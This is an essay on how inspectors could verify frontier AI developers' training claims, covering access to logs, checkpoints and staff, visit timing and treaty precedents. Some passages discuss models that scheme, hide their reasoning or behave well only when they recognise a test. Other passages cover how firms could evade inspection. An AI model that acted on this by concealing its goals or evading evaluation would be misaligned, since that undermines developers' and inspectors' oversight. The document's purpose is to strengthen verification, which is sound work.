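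Disclosing a random sample of environments would do the firm relatively little harm, since environments are mainly valuable in bulk. However, the earlier calculation for 147 environments required about 44,000 transcripts, which is harder to call a small sample.

### Checkpoints, from queries to full weights

Access to a checkpoint can range from sending it questions to holding a complete copy.

1. The inspector sends a fixed set of tests, and the firm runs them and returns the answers.
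2. The inspector queries the checkpoint directly and can follow up on surprising answers.
3. The inspector can also measure activity inside the model or train it further to see how it changes. Evaluators often call this deeper access "white-box".
4. The inspector has access to all the weights, which may stay on a computer in the firm's building.

Querying earlier checkpoints can reveal behaviour that has disappeared by the end of the run. Apollo Research is particularly concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The finished model would show no evidence of scheming if it schemed only when it was unlikely to be caught and nobody could understand its reasoning. Apollo Research thinks it likely, but is very uncertain, that an earlier checkpoint would be worse at hiding its scheming. It acknowledges that scheming might also emerge without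 ever being detectable.

There is better evidence that relevant behaviour changes during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, which mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 2% of cases at first and in over 20% later in reinforcement learning. A model that recognises a test can behave well during the test and then stop. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants evaluators to have white-box access, which might show why a model behaved well.

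A checkpoint that behaves badly in a test does not prove that training rewarded the behaviour, so the inspector would also have to find it in the training transcripts. Querying the model does not help verify a compute limit or a pause, and the firm could secretly answer the queries with a different model. An inspector with the full weights can calculate their hash and compare it with the one that the firm submitted during the run.

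Answering queries takes few resources, but competitors could use large amounts of the model's written reasoning to train their own models. Theft of the full weights would be far worse, since the thief would have the model itself. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site reduces this risk because the firm doesn't have to send passwords or other access credentials over the internet.

### Internal documents and messages

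Documents can show what a claim meant to the people who made it. If a firm says it paused training on its "latest models", the order to staff might list them. If the firm claims a slowdown, the inspector also needs the original training plans.

Documents can also show how the developer responded to problems. Apollo Research proposes "process reviews", in which the developer records each significant intervention in a run and what prompted it. Suppose the model starts to write about cheating. The developer might fix the faulty scoring program and go back to an earlier checkpoint, or train the model on examples of nicer-sounding reasoning. The second response may be reasonable once, but repeating it often enough may select for a model that hides its reasoning, even though no single dataset was meant to do that. Nobody yet knows how often a developer can safely repeat it.

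Staff can easily curate documents by writing them with an inspector in mind, leaving things out, or moving sensitive conversations to a channel that the inspector can't see.

Firms worry that a document could end up in court after an inspector has seen it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Internal messages are another difficulty because they mix relevant remarks with personal information and unrelated business plans, which take time to separate out.

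### Interviews with staff

Staff can explain undocumented practices, and their accounts may contradict the firm's. Interviews are especially useful for checking the claim that no other large run took place, because an employee might know about a site that does not appear in the records.

The chance that interviews will uncover a secret training run depends heavily on who chooses the interviewees. Suppose that 20 of a firm's 1,000 technical staff know about the run. If the inspector interviews 30 people at random, there is a 46% chance of including at least one of the 20. Interviewing about 140 would raise the chance to 95%. If the firm chooses the interviewees, it can exclude all 20. In its pilot with Apollo, OpenAI selects the staff whom the assessors may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

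Even employees who know what a firm is hiding may not tell inspectors. They may lie out of loyalty or stay silent out of fear, and the firm can coach them. Private interviews and protection against retaliation would help. The main burdens on the firm are staff time and the risk that someone will mention an unrelated secret. Interviews that reveal no violation can support other evidence, but they can't replace logs or a chip count.

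### The smallest sufficient sets

The table matches the forms of access to the five claims. Those marked "Required" together form the smallest set that would be enough to verify a claim, assuming the inspector chooses the samples and can check the logs against an independent source. Those marked "Helps" could expose a lie or explain other evidence.

| Form of access | Compute stayed within the limit | No other large run at declared sites | Declared data and methods | No reward for dangerous behaviour | Training paused |
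|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to data centres | Required | Required | – | – | Required |
| Cluster and scheduling logs | Required | Required | Helps | Required | Required |
| Training code and data | Required (code) | Required (code) | Required | Required | Required |
| Reinforcement learning environments and transcripts | – | – | Required if the run used them | Required | – |
| Checkpoints, queries only | – | – | Helps | Helps | – |
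| Checkpoints, full weights | Helps | – | Required | Required | Required |
| Documents and messages | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps (required for a slowdown) |
| Interviews with staff | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

None of the five sets is enough to rule out a large run at a site the inspector doesn't know about. None of the claims requires querying checkpoints, although this is among the easiest forms of access to grant. Scheduling logs appear in four of the five sets, partly because they can expose training that the firm left out of its record.

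### Parity with employees

A list of required access can quickly become outdated, and outsiders may not know which records exist. Charnock and colleagues propose a more flexible standard for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer. The evaluators would receive the same access as employees who conduct similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers who work on making the models behave as intended. They could also request more access, which the developer would have to grant unless it gave them a specific reason for refusing.

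The duty to give reasons for a refusal lets the evaluator challenge those reasons and take them into account when drawing conclusions, though the proposal does not ensure that the reasons are good. Without this duty, the evaluator has to argue for each document, and silence is enough to block a request.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a similar standard. It explicitly covers physical spaces and candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but excludes sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

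Parity makes it hard for the firm to argue that information is irrelevant to an outsider assessing risk, because the firm has already decided that someone doing the same work needs it. The access also changes automatically when the firm introduces a new system. Much of the preparation, such as vetting and issuing laptops, resembles what the firm already does for new employees.

But parity depends on which employee the inspector is compared with. A safety researcher may never enter a data centre or see how the firm allocates chips to other teams. To verify a compute limit, the inspector would need the same access as the people who run the clusters. Charnock and colleagues concentrate on the risks of AI systems that developers use internally, and mention compliance with commitments on the pace of development only as a possible extension. The employees they chose suit that focus, but verifying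 most of the claims in the table would require parity with different employees.

Giving inspectors the same access as employees is a good minimum for understanding how a firm works, but it is not enough to rule out deception. Employees generally have little reason to suspect that their employer has deleted records, and a firm running a secret project would hide it from most of them. An inspector may therefore need powers that no employee has, such as choosing random samples, installing independent sensors and interviewing people from other teams.

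### Other schemes for setting the level of access

Brundage and colleagues say that access should be proportionate to the certainty outsiders need and to the scope of the audit. The lowest of their four levels, which they recommend as a baseline for frontier AI in general, is an audit of a particular system over a limited period that relies heavily on information from the company. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. The highest level requires continuous verification.

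The proposal would let auditors see how a company allocates compute, which access equal to a safety researcher's might not include. Its higher audit levels are broader in scope as well as more certain, but an inspection doesn't always need both. Verifying a two-week pause requires very strong evidence about a small number of facts. An inspector could ignore most of the company's practices and still need to treat every log as possibly false.

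Apollo Research divides training-run assessments into three categories, according to whether the evaluator examines checkpoints, training data, or the developer's decisions during the run. It recommends that developers start with tests they can run on their own checkpoints, then build up to more sensitive access. One obstacle is that developers don't want to open their training data to evaluators who lack experience with it, and evaluators can't get that experience without access.

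By September, Apollo Research had become more ambitious. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for access equivalent to an employee's, arguing that some of the most serious risks arise inside the company long before a model's release. A day later, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed organising assessments around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. The principles concern scheming and the resulting loss of control, so they are not a general scheme for checking compute or pauses. But they do address how evaluators should use employee-level access, which granting that access leaves open.

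### Access is not evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection to judging inspections by how much inspectors can see. An evaluator could work on site with access to every company system and still learn nothing that supports the company's claim.

The investigation at OpenAI shows how inspectors could receive more records than they can reliably analyse. METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse. They worked on site for six days and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 and were often unreliable. More records would have made the analysis harder unless the investigators also had more time or better tools.

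Even when evaluators can analyse the evidence, they may not know what it proves. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that judging whether evidence supports a claim about agents has become harder, because evaluators have to follow everything an agent did and not just whether it succeeded. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable as an evaluation expands from one model to a system and then to several agents.

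Access works best when it is tied to a claim that the firm states in advance. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The same questions work for inspections. Suppose a firm says that it will stop all reinforcement learning on three named models for two weeks. Before the pause, it could agree with the inspector that any training update to these models or copies of them would falsify the claim. The inspector would then know which logs and checkpoints to request. The agreement would also keep the firm from later saying that it had meant only the largest model, and the inspector from presenting an office tour as verification.

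OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research partly follows this approach. According to thezvi, the agreement specifies four claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable.

A firm could use a narrow claim as an excuse for narrow access, choosing claims that are easy to prove and refusing to discuss anything else. Inspectors also find problems they did not expect. METR said that some of the weaknesses it found in Anthropic's monitoring would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of the company's systems. The claim should therefore set the minimum access, while parity and the right to ask for more let the inspector follow up on unexpected findings. A problem outside the original claim is a reason to state a new claim and test it.

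### A run on rented chips in a third country

These schemes mostly assume that the developer controls the evidence. But a developer might rent 20,000 H100s for 60 days from a cloud operator in another country, and the inspector might come from neither that country nor any organisation it belongs to. The developer would have the code, data, checkpoints and staff, while the operator would have the building, the chips, and the records of which machines it rented to whom.

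If the developer rents computing from a data center operator, giving an inspector the same access as the developer's employees would not get the inspector into the building, because the employees can't enter it either. The developer can promise its own full cooperation, but it can't grant access that only the operator controls. It could include a right of inspection in the rental contract, but the operator would probably owe that duty only to the developer, which might agree to drop it. The inspector would be safer with a direct agreement with the operator, signed before training starts. That agreement should require the operator to keep the logs after the rental ends, since it might otherwise delete them.

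Divided control helps an inspector who has access to both the developer and the operator, because the inspector can compare their records. The developer's declaration amounts to 28.8 million chip-hours, or about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the operator's invoices show 36 million, the additional 7.2 million could have provided another 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. To hide the difference, the developer would have to persuade the operator to falsify its invoices as well. The operator might agree to keep a valuable customer, but the developer would have to trust it with the secret.

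The operator's records show which machines the developer rented, how much power those machines used and perhaps how much data they exchanged. If the developer schedules its own jobs on the machines, only the developer's logs show whether it trained one model or two. The inspector would then need to match the two sets of records by machine and time.

The operator has other customers, who have not agreed to an inspection. It could let the inspector count the developer's 20,000 chips and keep the rest of the building closed. That might be enough to check the compute of the declared run, but the developer could have rented more chips in the next hall under another company's name. To rule this out, the inspector would need a register of who rents each chip in the building, perhaps with codes in place of customers' names, and some way to identify the customers with the most chips. The developer's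 payment records could help reveal rentals from other operators, but not those that someone else paid for.

The local government could also refuse to admit the inspector or prohibit the operator from sending its logs abroad. A local inspector trusted by both sides might be able to visit instead. Otherwise, the inspector could still recompute parts of the run on similar chips elsewhere and verify that the developer used the declared data and methods. The inspector could also find dangerous behaviour in the developer's training transcripts, but could not be confident that the transcripts were complete. However open the developer was, the inspector could not verify compliance with the compute limit or any pause, because the operator holds the evidence needed to check the developer's account.

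## When inspectors may come and how long they may stay

An access right has to specify when inspectors may use it, because an inspector with the right to read every log will learn little if the firm can delete the logs first. Agreements can use any of five arrangements, which differ in who picks the date and how much warning the firm gets.

- A scheduled visit takes place on a date both sides know well in advance, such as the first Monday of every quarter.
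- A permanent presence means that inspectors stay at a site for months or years, often with their own monitoring equipment.
- A triggered visit follows an event that the two sides defined beforehand, such as a serious incident or the start of a run above a certain size.
- An unannounced visit takes place on a date the inspector chooses, often at random. The firm learns of it a day ahead at most.
- A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site under suspicion, requested by another party to a treaty.

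Unannounced visits and challenge inspections both come at short notice, but a challenge inspection starts with an accusation, while an unannounced visit can be routine. The term "embedded assessment" describes where assessors work and what they can see, so their presence need not be permanent. METR's embedded assessment at Anthropic lasted three weeks.

### Notice and the time needed to remove evidence

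A visit can catch a violation only if the notice period is shorter than the time the firm needs to remove or hide the evidence. The notice period begins when the firm learns which site or record the inspector wants. It ends when the inspector has copied the record or sealed the room, which may be hours after arriving.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists doctored logs and concealed hardware as ways to evade data-centre inspections. Doctoring logs and concealing hardware take very different amounts of time.

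A firm can delete a log in seconds, so even two hours' notice is too long if the firm has the only copy. Hiding the deletion takes longer, because the firm must also change the backups and every independent record that could conflict with the new version, some of which other companies hold.

A firm could swap a checkpoint in minutes. For a model with 500 billion parameters, the weights and the training algorithm's running averages might occupy 7 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in under ten minutes. But the substitute must also pass recomputation, so the firm would have to train it, or forge a training record to match it, long before the visit.

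A firm can move a run to another cluster in minutes or hours by saving a checkpoint, copying it and resuming the run there. Copying 100 trillion tokens of training data, at four bytes each, would take about nine hours over the same connection, but the firm could store a second copy at the other site in advance. It would also need enough free chips there. The move would leave a gap in the first site's scheduling log and a new job in the second's, and power use would fall at the first site and rise at the second.

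Moving the chips themselves takes the longest. Suppose 25 technicians each need half an hour to remove a server. With 24 hours' notice, they could remove 1,200 of the 12,500 servers in the earlier example, or nearly 10%. With two hours' notice, they could remove 100.

Nuclear inspectors can give a day's notice because work with uranium or plutonium scatters tiny particles that are very hard to clean up completely. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*, inspectors may collect environmental samples even outside declared locations in countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the agency's rights. Deleting a file leaves no such residue, so an AI agreement that copied the nuclear notice periods would give firms far more time than they need to tamper with records.

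If the firm has to send the inspector hashes of its logs and checkpoints every day, it loses most of this advantage, however much notice it receives. It could still falsify a record before sending its hash, but it would have a day to do so instead of months.

### Scheduled and triggered visits

Scheduled visits suit claims tied to specific dates. To verify a two-week pause, an inspector could come once when it begins and again when it ends. Regular visits also let inspectors check whether the firm fixed earlier problems and whether the fixes still work.

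A firm can plan around scheduled inspections. A six-week training run can start and finish between quarterly visits, and staff have time to tidy documents and rehearse answers. If the firm must keep sealed logs until the next visit, the inspector can still discover a run that ended weeks earlier. No comparable record shows what staff said to each other or how carefully they worked between visits.

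Inspectors make triggered visits when something has changed. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a major increase in capability, a change to the monitoring of AI agents, or evidence that a safety control has failed. For training runs, one could add the resumption of a paused run or a large change to the reinforcement learning environments.

Many of the events that trigger an inspection are visible only inside the firm, so inspectors depend on the firm to notice them, decide that they count and report them. An inspection triggered by an incident also comes too late to prevent it. It's safer to include some triggers that others can observe, such as a cloud operator renting out more than a certain number of chips.

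The length of a triggered visit is hard to set in advance. METR and Redwood Research originally planned two days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. They needed six, because early drafts of their report exposed gaps in the data, and OpenAI agreed to two more visits. An inspector with a right to stay until the agreed questions are answered would not depend on the firm's goodwill for more time. Charnock and colleagues suggest combining such a right with a maximum stay, so that the firm doesn't face an open-ended commitment.

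A visit that the firm arranges case by case falls outside the five arrangements because it depends on the firm's permission. METR's assessment at Anthropic was one such visit. Firms may be more willing to invite inspectors when they expect good results, so a series of favourable reports could reflect the choice of dates.

### Unannounced visits

The Additional Protocol contains the best-known rules for inspections at short notice. States negotiated it after the 1991 Gulf War, when the world learned how far Iraq had got with a secret nuclear weapons programme (U.S. Department of State, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, 2002). By 31 March 2023, 141 states had an Additional Protocol in force (IAEA, 2023).

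In most cases, IAEA inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) explains that the minimum falls to two hours for any place on a nuclear site if they request access along with a routine or ad hoc inspection, or a check of the site's design. The IAEA may give even less notice in exceptional circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

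The two-hour rule adds surprise to a visit already under way. An AI inspector could do the same by arriving on a scheduled date and only then naming the server hall to be inspected. But the protocol does not allow unlimited spot checks. The State Department notes that the IAEA may not verify states' declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The agency uses its wider access to look for undeclared activity or to resolve a specific question.

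The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty kept the inspection site secret in another way. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each side could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five (U.S. Department of State, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987). Inspectors announced their visit in advance but named the site only after landing. The host then had to get them there within nine hours, and they could stay for 24 hours, or up to 32 if their escorts agreed. Under similar rules, a firm with ten data centres would know that inspectors were coming but not where, so it would have to hide evidence at all ten to be safe.

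For sealed records, how long the firm has to keep them matters more than surprise. Suppose a prohibited run lasts six weeks and the firm destroys all the evidence when it ends. Four visits on random days of the year have a 39% chance of catching the run in progress, and reaching 95% would take 25 visits. If logs record the run and the firm has to keep them for 100 days, four random visits have an 86% chance of detecting it. Quarterly scheduled visits would detect it every time, because each log would still exist when the inspector next came.

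Unannounced visits are more useful for checking things that nobody can seal, such as the number of chips in a building or how staff normally behave. Charnock and colleagues expect them to add little where evidence is hard to manipulate, and firms may resist them. A firm needs time to vet inspectors and arrange their laptops, though it could do this in advance for a pool of inspectors. A surprise inspection might also force the firm to interrupt a large run. If 100,000 chips cost $30,000 each and last four years, each idle hour wastes about $86,000 of hardware.

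### Permanent presence

Under the INF Treaty, each side could also monitor the exits of one of the other side's missile plants continuously for up to 13 years. On 2 July 1988, 24 American inspectors began work at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each side could station up to 30 people, who watched the gates day and night and patrolled the perimeter but could not enter the plant.

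The Votkinsk plant still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. Inspectors therefore weighed and measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could choose a canister and look inside. The two sides later clashed over using X-rays to image the missiles.

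Stationing inspectors permanently at the gates works for missiles because they must leave the factory through a gate before they can be used. Inspectors at a data centre's gates could catch servers leaving, but a prohibited training run doesn't require anything to pass through the gates, and the finished model can be sent out over a network. To verify training, permanent inspectors would also need access to the scheduler, the logs and the power supply.

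Some American regulators station inspectors on site. Charnock and colleagues report that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency maintains a continuous presence at the banks it supervises that have more than $500 billion in assets. Meat producers may not slaughter animals without a federal inspector present. Under a similar rule for AI training, inspectors could halt a run by leaving.

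Resident inspectors with good access could notice a job that appears overnight or a changed monitoring setting. They would also learn how the firm normally works, which would help them recognise what is unusual. They would not see a secret run at another site, and staff who wanted to hide something could learn the inspectors' habits and avoid the systems they watch.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment now, with periodic visits of flexible length as a stopgap where it isn't yet feasible. They argue mainly that developers change models, tools and monitoring so often that a visit's findings soon go out of date. Resident inspectors could also begin investigating an incident without negotiating a new contract, and follow a repair until it worked.

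The argument for a permanent embedded assessment is strongest for AI agents that developers use internally, because a test may no longer apply once someone gives the agent new permissions. It is weaker for verifying a compute limit, because a sealed log is equally good evidence three months later. Neither of the two embedded assessments described lasted more than three weeks, so the benefits of a permanent one are still largely a prediction.

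Continuous assessment also requires the firm to provide supervised workspaces and the time of engineers, security staff and lawyers for as long as the inspectors remain. The burden on evaluators may be relatively greater, since few organisations can do this work and staff who spend a year at one developer are unavailable to test another's models. But resident inspectors need only one round of vetting and setup, and they may interrupt runs less than surprise visitors do because they can wait to test servers until a hardware fault has stopped the run.

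Resident inspectors may also grow too close to the firm. Those who see the engineers every day can start to share their view of which problems matter, and some may hope for a job there. The pay gap makes this a serious concern. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari put the salaries of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier AI firms may earn $500,000–3 million.

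Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues from outside the firm periodically review the residents' findings. They also point to an American law that imposes a one-year ban on certain senior bank examiners taking paid work at a bank they supervised. Replacing residents every few years would help too, but would lose the knowledge that makes them valuable. Andersson Sundén et al. blame a seven-year limit on employment for a brain drain at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

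### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request an inspection of a suspicious site in another, whether or not that state has declared the site.

1. The requesting state names the site and explains its concern. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours in which it can vote to stop the inspection.
2. At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, the OPCW's Director-General tells the inspected state which site they want to see.
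3. Within 12 hours of their arrival in the country, the inspected state starts recording all vehicles that leave the site.
4. Within 36 hours of their arrival, it takes them to the edge of the site. It may propose a different boundary from the one requested.
5. Within 108 hours of their arrival, it must give them access inside the requested boundary, though the two sides negotiate how much.
6. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree.

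The inspected state could therefore have five days or more between learning the location and letting inspectors in. In that time, an AI developer could delete its logs, swap its checkpoints and move the job elsewhere, and none of this would appear in a record of departing vehicles. Hiding a large data centre would be much harder. At the rate in the earlier example, 25 technicians could remove 6,000 servers in five days, but they would leave behind the racks, cooling equipment and power supply that served them.

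A challenge inspection could help verify the hardest claim to check, that no other large run took place. It could confirm that an undeclared data centre exists and how big it is, but it would probably reveal little about what the chips had been calculating. Someone also has to suspect the site first and be willing to make the accusation.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) considered using the procedure after a 2018 chemical attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people, and called it "uncharted territory".

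Governments have accused one another of violations without requesting an inspection, so the threat of inspection may not fully explain the lack of requests by deterring violations. Cuba, for example, accused the United States of breaking the Convention at its base in Guantanamo Bay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. States may also hold back because an accuser could have to reveal what its spies know, invite a counter-accusation, or see a guilty state claim vindication if inspectors arrive too late. These explanations can't be tested against actual requests because there is no record of any.

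### Inspection clauses in 33 treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that in bilateral treaties, states inspect each other in 95% of the mechanisms, and 4.9% of mechanisms use inspectors from an international institution. In multilateral treaties, 47.4% use inspectors from an international institution.

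They also found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by states. For example, the IAEA has cameras and seals at declared facilities, and the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban has 337 monitoring facilities worldwide. The researchers conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring of computing, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

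These ratios depend on very few cases. If each of the 99 mechanisms belongs to either a bilateral or a multilateral treaty, the published percentages fit only one split: 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. Reclassifying a single bilateral mechanism as institutional would reduce the ratio between the two rates from nearly 10 to about 7. The mechanisms also aren't independent, because the same negotiators designed all those in a given treaty, and later treaties often borrow from earlier ones.

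A dataset of this size can show what states have been willing to sign, and the difference between bilateral and multilateral treaties is too large for a few coding errors to explain. It cannot show that remote monitoring catches more violations, because it records which methods treaties provide for, not how well they worked. It also cannot separate the effect of using institutional inspectors from that of the subject matter, since cameras and seals suit nuclear material in storage whoever sends the inspectors. The findings are best treated as a source of ideas, because they came from a two-day research event in April 2026 and the article does not explain its method for classifying the mechanisms.

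Under one of those ideas, which the researchers propose, unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without any state having to make an accusation. A monitoring network would look for such activity in power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and data that firms volunteer.

An automatic trigger needs a very low rate of false alarms. The power-use detector by Kimpson and colleagues gave a false alarm in 1% of the time windows without a large training run. With five-minute windows, that would be about three false alarms per site every day. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce the number, but a harmless job with a power-use pattern like that of a training run could still trigger them repeatedly. A firm that knew the threshold could also try to stay just below it. After an alarm, inspectors could first request the sealed logs for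 that period and travel to the site only if the logs did not explain the alarm.

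## What the inspected firm may withhold

Even if inspectors arrive in time to catch a violation, the firm may refuse to show them a room, a file or a model. Honest firms can have good reasons to refuse, which dishonest firms will also give. The four main grounds for refusal are trade secrets, the security of model weights, personal data and legal privilege, and national security.

### The case for each ground

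Trade secrets need the most protection when a small amount of information holds most of their value, as with a training method. A court can punish a competitor for using a stolen method, but it can't make the competitor's engineers forget it. Firms may also fail to notice which details give a secret away. In 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley opposed a plan to inspect biological facilities partly for this reason. According to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he warned that a plant's total capacity could reveal the size of its market, and that the layout of ordinary equipment could reveal why it was efficient. A data centre's scheduling log can also reveal a firm's research priorities.

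Security is a separate ground for withholding model weights, because a thief who has the weights doesn't need to know how the firm made them. An inspector could be a spy, be careless, or lose a password to someone else. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts about these risks. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), rates permission to read a model's weights as a high risk for theft. It gives the example of Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta distributed it to approved outside researchers in 2023. In another case, from August 2025, attackers stole a trusted chatbot supplier's credentials and used them to take large amounts of its clients' data.

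These examples show that outsiders with legitimate access can become a channel for theft, but none involves an inspector who stole a model while working on a developer's premises, and Meta had given researchers copies to take away. Hurel and colleagues call their risk ratings indicative, and Google supported their project. Firms run a similar risk with their own staff. American prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the company's AI data centres. The evidence therefore supports refusing to hand over copies much more strongly than refusing supervised work on site.

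The third ground protects people who never agreed to an inspection. Training transcripts may contain customers' conversations, and internal messages may mention an employee's illness. Legal privilege protects a lawyer's confidential advice to a client. If a firm voluntarily shows that advice to an outsider, an American court may decide that the firm has given up the protection, and opponents in a lawsuit could then demand the document. A firm that fears this may stop asking its lawyers frank questions, including whether it is keeping its safety promises. But privilege doesn't cover the facts underlying the advice, so a firm could withhold a lawyer's memo about a training pause but not the scheduling log that the lawyer read.

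National security is the hardest ground for secrecy to dismiss, because disclosure could harm people outside the firm, and the firm cannot accept that risk for them. A developer may do classified work for an army, or hold test results that show how to get weapons advice from a model. Disclosing classified information may also be a crime. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the transparency needed to show compliance is believed to make a state less secure. National security is also the easiest ground to abuse, since the evidence that would justify the secrecy is secret too. A private firm should at least have to show that the government concerned agrees with its claim.

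### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors get enough access to answer their question, within agreed limits that protect secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets rules for managed access during challenge inspections (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*). The inspected state must allow the greatest degree of access it can, given its constitutional obligations on property and searches. It may protect national security and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but it may not use these rights to conceal a violation.

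The table lists the Convention's main protective measures and suggests an equivalent of each for a training run.

| Measure in the Convention | Possible equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Take unrelated product plans out of a document folder |
| Cover sensitive equipment | Cover the network cabling while inspectors count chips |
| Log off computers and turn off data displays | Hide the screens that show other projects |
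| Test samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals | Search the training data only for prohibited material |
| Let inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter | Let inspectors choose a set number of servers or training environments |
| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors | Let one inspector read the reward settings |

Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable and must not look for clearly irrelevant information. They may not keep irrelevant material they collect by accident. The team may not include anyone from the country that requested the inspection. An AI agreement could similarly exclude people who work for the inspected firm's competitors.

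Managed access differs from refusal because an inspected party that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to provide another way to resolve the concern. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Barring inspectors from a server hall would be a refusal unless the firm offered an alternative, such as letting them count the racks from the door and attach their meter to the power cable.

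However, the Convention requires only an effort, so a state could try several alternatives without inspectors learning anything new. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these rules would settle a real dispute.

The rules also leave open who should decide on the state's behalf what to cover. In August 2000, Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, representing the American drug industry and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), argued in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* that the managers of private sites should decide instead of the government. Their reason was that managers know what is confidential and how else they could satisfy inspectors. This is a good reason to let managers propose restrictions. Letting them make the final decision is riskier, because they also have the most to hide if the site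 has broken the rules.

### A criterion for acceptable restrictions

People who negotiate AI inspections have no common standard for judging such proposals. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that there is still no shared operational definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards. One simple criterion would be to accept a restriction if inspectors can still confirm or refute the claim without the withheld item.

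Any substitute a firm offers for withheld evidence must be able to refute the firm's claim. If the firm replaces its full logs with a selection of clean ones, the selection will agree with its claim whether or not the claim is true. The substitute should also provide roughly the same confidence as the original evidence, and do so before the inspection ends. Restrictions must be judged together, because an inspector might manage without the power readings or without the usage logs, but not without both.

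Suppose a firm claims that its site hosted no undeclared training run above 10^25 FLOP in the past year. It lets the inspector into every room except one, which it says contains classified work. A tamper-proof meter shows that the closed room never drew more than 65 kilowatts. An H100 chip and its share of the server use about 1.3 kilowatts at full load, so the room could have powered about 50 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would have performed about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Even chips ten times as efficient would have stayed below 10^25 FLOP. If the inspector has ruled out other power sources, they can confirm the claim without entering the room.

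If the room drew 2 megawatts, it could have powered about 1,500 chips, which could have performed 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could no longer settle the question from the meter, and the firm would have to offer something else, such as entry for an inspector with a security clearance. Even a 65-kilowatt reading would not be enough to verify a claim that the firm had paused all reinforcement learning, because the firm could break that promise with 50 chips. Whether the firm may keep the room closed therefore depends on the claim being verified.

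A restriction that fails the criterion may still be justified. The government might have good reasons to keep everyone out of the 2-megawatt room, for example. In that case, the inspector should report the claim as unverified, which is neither an accusation nor a finding of compliance. Even when a restriction passes, the withheld item might have revealed a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

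### Training data, environments and weights

The first case is a request for all the training data when a firm claims that it used only the data it declared and that none of it was prohibited. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk for letting an adversary reconstruct a model. Inspectors also have little use for their own copy, since a person reading 300 tokens a minute without stopping would need more than 600,000 years to get through 100 trillion tokens.

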